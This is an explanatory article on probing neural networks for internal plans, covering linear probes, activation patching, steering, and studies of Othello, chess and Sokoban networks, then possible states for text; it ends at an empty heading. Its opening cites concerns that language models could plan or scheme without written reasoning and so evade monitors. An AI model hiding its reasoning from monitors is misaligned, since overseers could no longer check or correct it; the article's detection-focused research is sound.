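# Probing for plans in open-ended text, where there is no board state to probe for

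## What a planning probe measures

A planning probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out whether those numbers already carry information about what the network will do several steps later. Some of the clearest results come from networks that play board games and puzzles, where researchers can list every legal move and see which one the network makes. Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, are harder to study. Their stories, answers and working code seem to require forethought, but they often produce them without writing down a plan, and open-ended text has no list of legal moves.

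*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) warns that a model that could pursue a goal without writing it down might scheme without alerting its monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of the Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

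### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

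Within a layer, two things happen to the vector at each position. An attention step brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, transforms what is there. Both steps add their output to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write this as a running sum, which in words comes to:

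vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, and activations are what a probe reads.

Attention lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The prefix is all the text that the model has received and written up to a given point.

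An activation cannot depend on later tokens, so any information about the ninth token in the activation at the fifth must come from the first five tokens and from what the model learned in training. Each run starts from the text alone, so the model has no private memory that persists between runs. If it has an unwritten plan, the plan is in activations that the model recomputes from the prefix every time (or fetches from a cache, which is equivalent). The plan can affect later words because later positions attend to earlier ones.

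### Training a linear probe

A first example, unrelated to planning, is testing whether an activation carries the sentiment of a film review. The investigator collects several thousand reviews that readers have already labelled positive, neutral or negative, runs the model on each one, and stores the activation at the last token in a chosen layer, along with the review's label. The property that the labels record, here sentiment, is the probe target.

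A linear probe has one weight vector for each possible label. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the score, or logit, of label k:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the activation and w_k is the weight vector for that label. The dot means that the probe multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, so the score is high when the activation points in the same direction as the weights. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

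p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Training starts from arbitrary probe weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p over all training examples, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The loss on a single example is about 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The language model's weights do not change during training.

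The investigator then scores the probe on examples held out of training. With 1,600 weights per label and only a few hundred reviews, a probe could fit chance patterns in its training set and fail on new reviews.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used such probes to compare the layers of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate with a linear rule in deeper layers.

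Researchers keep probes simple because a more flexible probe, with layers of its own, might compute the property from other information in the activation. A high score would then reflect the probe's ability as much as the model's. Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex probe can even construct the property from noise. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe reached 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones, the 85% would be very weak evidence that the model represents the property.

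The label may also be obvious from the input. Anyone who has read the first lines of a recipe for onion soup can predict that onions will come up again, so a probe that predicts the same thing from activations is not evidence of a plan. One can check for this by training a second predictor on the input alone and measuring how far the probe outperforms it. Bush and colleagues trained such a predictor on their network's raw observation, a grid of symbols recording what is on each square of the game board. For a language model, the equivalent is a text-only baseline, which is given the prefix but not the activations.

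### Presence and use

If a probe passes all of these tests, the information is present in the activation in a form that a linear rule can read out, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a good score can mislead: the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. A bad score is not conclusive either, because the model may hold the information in a form too complicated for the probe.

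To find out what information a model uses, researchers change an activation and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as saving a model's activations on one input, then overwriting some of the activations in a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. The model outputs "Paris" for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" for "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that single activation was enough, in that setting, to change the output. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information lies elsewhere.

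In their own demonstration, the replacement activation came from layer 20 at the word "Tower". Converting that activation directly into vocabulary scores ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, but patching it in made the model answer "Paris". So reading an activation and testing its effect can give different impressions of what it contains.

Steering adds a vector to an activation, whereas patching replaces the activation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it while the model processed a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want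 to be with you forever." They also built a vector for weddings. Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A probe's weight vector can also be used for steering, because it is a direction that one can add to an activation. If w_k is the direction the probe uses to detect label k, then adding w_k should push the network towards behaving as though k were true. Bush and colleagues did this to a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and could often make it take a longer route than it otherwise would.

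Interventions also have weaknesses. A steering vector may change several properties at once, or produce the expected output by a route the model does not normally take, so Barez and colleagues treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because deleting the probe's direction from an activation can leave behaviour unchanged if the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

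### What counts as planning

A definition of planning has to exclude the fast, well-drilled reaction. A network that recognises a position and produces a good reply from habit may play very well without planning at all. Bush and colleagues take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and count a network as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
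- those plans influence it when it acts.

Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains networks by reward, usually required an explicit world model, a component that computes what follows from each action. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement. Under their definition, a network must still predict consequences, but it may do so by any means. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a world model during training.

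The three conditions require different evidence. Even a high probe score can support only the first, by showing that activations represent future actions or their effects. The second requires evidence that the network abandons or repairs bad plans, such as a decoded route that changes after it runs into a wall. The third requires an intervention.

Research on language models tends to distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an early internal representation of a later word or property causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the model uses this representation to choose the words in between, so that they lead up to the later one. Hanna and Ameisen require both, and the planned word must lie at least two tokens ahead so that there is something in between to choose. They insist on causation because prediction alone doesn't show planning. If a model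 prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but nobody would say that counting in twos takes a plan.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." When the model has read as far as "Texas", it may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation of Austin to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" follows naturally from "The capital of Texas" whatever the city is. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" does depend on the noun that comes next.

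Papers define forward planning somewhat differently. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later word, and adds the causal requirement only for planning it calls "successful". Probe results alone could therefore support a claim of forward planning under this definition, but not under Hanna and Ameisen's. The paper also distinguishes implicit planning, which stays in the activations, from explicit planning, which the model writes out. Its evidence on rhymes and answers to questions comes from steering at a single token and checking both the later word and the words before it.

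Neither version requires evaluation. A representation of "accountant" that causes both "an" and "accountant" satisfies the forward and backward conditions even if the model never compared "accountant" with another word. That meets two of the three conditions in Bush and colleagues' standard. The third, comparing courses of action by their outcomes, is much of what people ordinarily mean by planning.

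### The missing label

The logits, loss, held-out test, patching and steering all work the same way for text as for games, but the labels do not transfer directly. To train a probe for plans, an investigator must label each activation with the future event that the plan is supposed to concern, chosen from a fixed set of alternatives. Sokoban provides both the event and the alternatives. For each square of the board, the finished game shows which of four directions the network next stepped onto it from, or that it never did.

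A probe needs labels, which a game supplies through its board and rules. In a half-written story, the event to predict could be the next noun, the last word of the line, the mood of the final paragraph or the name of the murderer. No rules determine which of these to predict or list what the model could have written instead, so the labels have to come from another source.

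## What the board supplied in Othello, chess and Sokoban

In the game studies, the labels came from the rules of Othello, from annotated chess puzzles, and from a Sokoban network's own finished games. Only the chess and Sokoban labels are about the future, so only those studies bear directly on planning. This section starts with Othello because it is the simplest case of reading a board from a network's activations and editing it.

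### Othello: the present board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in a game from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The larger of their two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves, and the training did not reward winning.

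The model trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising transcripts could not explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues removed every game beginning with C5, one of the four opening moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

The labels are easy to produce, because a short program can replay the game transcript and record each square as black, white or empty after every move. With these labels, linear probes never got below an error rate of 20%, while the same probes on an untrained network had an error rate of about 27%. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer, against 26.2% on the untrained network. This gap suggests that the more flexible probe was not simply computing the board by itself.

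To test whether the model used its internal board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, changed its disc (from white to black, for example), and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. This changed which moves were legal, and the rules give the new list exactly. If the new board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted both the legal moves left out and the illegal moves included as mistakes. Measured against the new list, the unedited model averaged 2.68 mistakes and the edited model 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. None of the model's training games passed through those positions, so it must have been working out moves from the edited board.

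In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot use this representation to identify black discs on every turn. With the labels mine, yours and empty, a linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% with the colour labels. Always guessing the most common colour for that square at that point in the game gave 61.8%.

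Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single probe direction to the activations in each layer, which cut the average number of mistakes from 2.723 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

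The relabelling in Othello matters for text because a linear probe on a story could also fail if its labels don't match the model's own representation. The Othello investigators knew the complete state of the game and still started with labels that didn't match. A story has no board to replay that could suggest better ones.

The board after move 20 is determined by moves 1 to 20, so a probe that reads it perfectly shows that the model has kept track of past moves, which is not evidence of planning. A plan concerns moves 21 onwards, and neither study trained a probe for those. The model also had little reason to look ahead, since it only had to continue games of random moves. It does not always work out the full board before the legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete position, perhaps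 because simpler rules suffice once few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed its predictions in those late positions.

### Chess: a future line known in advance

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. It receives a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. Because the network is given the current board, the researchers asked whether it also works out later moves before choosing the first one, or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

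Leela's network has 15 layers of the same general kind as a language model's, but with one position per square of the board instead of one per token. Each layer therefore has 64 activations, one for each square. Attention runs in both directions between squares. The final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network would store information about a future move at that move's squares, which narrowed down the activations they had to examine.

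They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and the best line of play for both sides. Counting each player's turn as one move, the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

Many puzzles yield to rules of thumb, so they used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million, to remove the easy ones. A puzzle stayed in the set if it passed three tests:

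- the weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves;
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of them;
- the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The second test is needed because a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent the correct line. The third test ensures that the opponent's reply is nearly forced. Otherwise the third move would depend on the opponent's choice, and no probe could predict it reliably. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

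#### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching needs a second position that differs from the first in a relevant way. If the two boards differ too much, most activations change and we learn little from the patch. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small alterations of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an alteration only if it lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while hardly lowering the weak network's estimate of that move. They also discarded alterations that gave the solver a much better position. Of the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's preferences least. The two boards therefore look alike to a player relying on simple rules but have different best moves.

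They then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In the knight puzzle, the altered board differed at h6, and patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the last layers, it came from patching g6, where Leela's next move would land.

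The pattern held across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the landing square of the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. Taking the largest of 61 effects favours the other squares, but the effect of the third move's landing square was still more than three times as large.

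The twelfth attention head in layer 12 appeared to carry the information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces, such as the knight or the rook. Preventing the heads that matched the third move's piece from passing on information from that move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that the network uses information about what the piece would do once it got there.

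#### Reading off the third move

The probe copies the form of that attention head. It takes the activation at the first move's landing square, compares it with the activation at every square y on the board, and gives y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here h_y is the activation at y, h_1 is the activation at the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same constant is added to every score, so the formula omits that constant. After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct landing square for the third move in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela was correct for 15%.

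The 92% applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The random copy is also a limited baseline, because it shows how well the probe can do with scrambled activations, not how well a good predictor could guess the third move from the board. The puzzle filter partly fills this gap, because the weak network predicts moves using only the board, and it gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.

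As a side effect, the filter raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. That share was 47% in the original collection and 83% after filtering. The effects were generally weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

#### Longer lines and overridden solutions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still above that of a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth landed elsewhere, but almost no effect when the fourth and fifth shared a square. This looks more like a mechanism tuned to particular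 exchanges than a general procedure for searching deeper.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so their results could not show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela was about evenly split between two good first moves, each with its own continuation. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is some evidence that Leela weighs the two lines against each other, which comes close to the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require of planning. But Cruz concluded that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

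A different problem is that Leela can get a puzzle wrong even when one of its intermediate layers preferred the winning move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by converting the activations after every layer into move probabilities. After applying filters like those of the earlier study, they had 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, 87.3% of which involved a sacrifice. Leela was still looking ahead in these puzzles. A probe could read the correct third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention connection still lowered the probability of the correct first move.

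Sandmann and colleagues traced the failure to a preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. When they steered the network at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering.

This exposes a weakness in using the best line as the label. On a forgotten puzzle, a probe can correctly decode a continuation that the network will not play. The information is present and has some influence, but the decoded line is a wrong forecast of the network's next move. Predicting what a network will do requires labels taken from its actual behavior.

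### Sokoban: labels from the finished game

Bush and colleagues took their labels from behaviour. In their version of Sokoban, a network moves an agent around an 8×8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for each grid square, and runs through them three times before every action.

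They probed for two properties of a square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each property has five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. NEVER means that the event will not happen again before the game ends.

#### A worked example

An example grid has two rows and four columns, with walls all round it. The agent starts at A1, the only box is at B2, and the target is at B4.

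| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | agent | | | |
| **B** | | box | | target |

Suppose the network moves the agent down, right and right. The first move takes the agent from A1 to B1. The second takes it onto B2 and pushes the box to B3, and the third takes it onto B3 and pushes the box onto the target. With the game over, the investigator can go back and label the starting position:

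| Square | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | UP | NEVER |
| B2 | LEFT | RIGHT |
| B3 | LEFT | RIGHT |
| All others | NEVER | NEVER |

B2 gets LEFT in one column and RIGHT in the other because the agent arrives from the left and pushes the box to the right. B4 gets NEVER for box push direction because the box stays there. The labels change during the game. After the first move, B1 becomes NEVER because the agent will not step onto it again.

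Now suppose the network had first moved from A1 to A2 and back before playing the same three moves. At the start, A2 would get the label LEFT and A1 the label RIGHT for agent approach direction, although no efficient solution visits either square. The labels record what the network later does, optimal or not, so the investigator needs no solver or annotated solution. This part of the method can carry over to text, because a language model's finished answer can supply labels for the activations that came before it, and nobody has to know the best answer.

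#### Scores and baselines

The simplest probe reads the 32 numbers at one square and predicts that square's class, which takes 160 weights. A larger version reads a 3×3 patch of squares. Bush and colleagues trained both on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares are labeled NEVER, so a probe that always answered NEVER would be accurate but useless. They used the F1 score instead, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for a class that are right with the share of that class's true cases that it finds. They then averaged the scores for the five classes with equal weight. The table gives these averages, computed from their class-by-class results for the second layer.

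| Property | Probe reads | From activations | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 patch | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A larger patch improves the raw-board baseline a great deal and the activation probe very little, as we would expect if the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square. But the baseline is weak because it applies a linear rule to a small part of the board. A full Sokoban solver, given the whole board, could predict much of a good player's route. The comparison therefore shows that the network has computed a route, not that the route was unpredictable from the board.

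They also probed the Sokoban network for a more obvious label, the action it would take in exactly n steps, for n from 1 to 10. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they only slightly beat the raw-board baseline. The network seems to store its plan by location rather than by time. The nearest equivalent in text would be a probe for the word exactly n tokens ahead, and the Sokoban result shows that such a probe can do poorly even when a plan exists.

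#### From decoded routes to behaviour

The labels decoded across the whole board form arrows that tend to join boxes to targets. In one example, the first decoded plan sent a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next few passes through the layers, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the decoded plans came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. The corridor example suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but it is a selected case. The improvement with extra passes is systematic, but a process that completes a route without comparing alternatives could in principle produce it.

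The steering test used levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's NEVER direction to activations along the short route and a directional vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test steering of the agent's own path and 200 to test steering of a box's path.

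For the agent's path, steering succeeded in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of attempts in the first, second and third layers. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 33.7%, 29.8% and 27.8%. For the box's path, steering succeeded in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% of attempts with trained probes, and 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1% with untrained ones. Success rates varied widely among untrained probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the first-layer box result, where the gap is smallest, is the least secure. The other results are hard to explain unless the network uses these representations to choose its route.

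In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and showed that the plan can be read without a probe. The 32 numbers at each square form 32 grids per layer, called channels. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that track future paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go down. Wiping the stored values in these 59 channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap.

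Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to make the network take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. They also used the network's weights to work out how it builds a route. Paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last steps, which allows an alternative to replace it. This mechanism is firmer evidence that the network drops bad plans than a handful of decoded examples. But they could recognise a "down" channel only because each channel corresponds to the board square by square.

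### The separate services of a game

The board helped researchers in several ways, though not in all the same ways in each game. The table lists these separately because a researcher working with text may find a good replacement for some but not others. Making small changes, for example, may be harder in prose, where altering one word can change what any sensible writer would put next.

| Service | Othello | Chess | Sokoban |
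|---|---|---|---|
| Naming states | A program works out the contents of each square from the moves | The network receives the position | The network receives the grid |
| Listing legal moves | The rules give the full list for any board, including edited ones | Each move is a pair of squares, so the probe chooses among 64 | Four directions, plus NEVER |
| Giving a correct future line | Not needed, since the labels describe the present | Lichess supplies the best line with each puzzle | Not used; the network's own finished game supplies the labels |
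| Locating information in the network | Little help, since the activation at the latest move covers the whole board | One activation per square in every layer | 32 numbers per square in every layer |
| Supplying minimal changes | Change one disc | Add or remove a pawn, or move a piece, and check the result with a weaker network | Change the activations at a few squares along a route |
| Selecting hard cases | Not needed for reading the current board | Keep puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not | Build levels with a short and a long route |
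| Scoring interventions | Count mistakes against the legal moves on the edited board | Measure the fall in log odds of the one winning move | Check whether the network solves the level by the chosen route |

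## What could count as a state or an action in text

Formally, the state is the whole prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning call this a token-level decision process. The prefix is a complete state because a trained model's output probabilities depend only on it. The legal moves are the tokens in the vocabulary, but every token is legal after every prefix, so knowing the legal moves doesn't help predict the next token.

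Treating the token sequence as the state does not help either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be 10^20 plausible sequences. A probe learns a label from many examples that share it, and apart from quotations and stock phrases, almost no sequence of that length occurs twice. Sequences also come without labels. In Othello, "D3 is empty" is true in millions of different games, which is why a probe could learn it. Probing text requires a similarly small set of states or actions that recur and have labels.

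### Units of action

One option is to use a unit larger than the token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's activations into discrete codes that serve as coarse states, then measures how many tokens ahead they carry information. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) takes a reading after each sentence of a story. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats each statement in a logic puzzle as a single step.

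| Unit | What one can count | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Entries in a fixed vocabulary, each with a probability | Meaning, since a token may be a fragment of a word | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
| Word | How often a particular word appears, and where | Other words that would have done the same job | Hanna and Ameisen's planned words |
| Sentence | Sentences, and a rating of the text after each one | Which word in the sentence made the difference | Bigelow and colleagues |
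| Paragraph | Topics and their order | The course of the argument within a paragraph | Attempts to decode the next paragraph from the line break before it |
| Reasoning step | Steps, and whether each follows from the earlier ones | Any working the model does not write down | Vafa and colleagues, with one puzzle statement as a step |
| Tool call | Calls to a fixed list of tools, with their inputs and results | The text between calls, including the reasons for them | Logs of AI agents |

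Treating larger units of text as actions shortens the sequence but lengthens the list of possible actions. A 400-word story is roughly 500 choices from a closed list of 50,000 tokens, or perhaps 25 choices from an endless list of sentences. To count sentences as actions, an investigator has to sort them into types such as "introduces a character" or "reveals a clue", and so has to decide which labels matter. Tool calls are the closest to game moves, because the software fixes the list of tools and records what each call did. But models only make them when working as agents, so they don't help with a story or a letter.

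### States as predictions

A different way to shrink the state space is to group prefixes by what can follow them. James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed this for physical processes in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved its main properties. Two histories belong to the same causal state if

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2) for every possible future.

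One can build these states by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting the groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that they predict the future as well as the entire history does, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. They also showed that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so an observer who knows the current state no longer needs the history.

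#### A worked example

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that writes 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats. It has three hidden states:

- Z, in which it must write 0;
- O, in which it must write 1;
- C, in which it tosses the coin.

An observer who joins at a random moment sees the symbols but not the state, and can only hold a probability for each state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state, and each new symbol x updates it:

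new b(j) = Σ_i b(i) · T_ij(x) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the current probability of state i, T_ij(x) is the chance that a process in state i writes x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x, which makes the new values sum to one.

At the start, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 0. The process cannot have been in O. Z always writes 0 and C writes it half the time, so the process is twice as likely to have been in Z as in C. It has since moved on, so it is now in O with probability 2/3 and in Z with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 1, the process cannot have been in Z, so it was in O and is now in C.

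| Seen so far | Z | O | C | P(next symbol is 0) | P(next two are 01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the next two, so they represent different states. The histories 01001 and 01101 lead to the same state, because after either one the observer is certain that a coin toss comes next, and the earlier toss (the third symbol) no longer affects what follows.

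#### Two related definitions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) developed a similar idea for reinforcement learning, where the observer also acts. It represents the state as a list of probabilities for selected future events, called tests. In the coin example, the last two columns of the table would be enough. Their values are 1 and 1 when the process is certainly in Z, 0 and 0 in O, and 1/2 and 0 in C, and a mixture of states gives the corresponding mixture of values. The paper proves that the number of tests needed never exceeds the number of hidden states in the smallest standard model of the system. Representing state this way is attractive for text because nobody can name the hidden states of a novel, but one can ask how likely a particular event is.

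The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in formal language theory, concerns which sequences are allowed, regardless of how probable they are. If the coin in the example landed on 0 in 90% of tosses, the probabilities would change but the allowed sequences would not. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. If the number of equivalence classes is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the allowed sequences. In such a machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

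### Belief states inside neural networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, tracks belief states when trained only to predict the next symbol. They could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence, so the probe had an exact target. The probe was a linear regression from activations to the observer's probabilities.

One of their processes has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The regression recovered this shape from activations of only 64 numbers, including on the 80% of the data they held out. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

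Another process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the decoded belief states matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95 (the share of variation explained, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information about later symbols that it did not need to predict the next one. No single layer held all of this information, and the probe succeeded only when it read every layer at once, so a planning probe that reads one layer could miss a plan.

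Shai and colleagues point out that in board games such as Othello and chess, the position determines what can follow, so the belief state is the board. They expect natural language to have more hidden states than an activation has dimensions, so a model could hold only a compressed version of the belief state. They did not intervene on the activations.

#### From trained networks to ordinary language models

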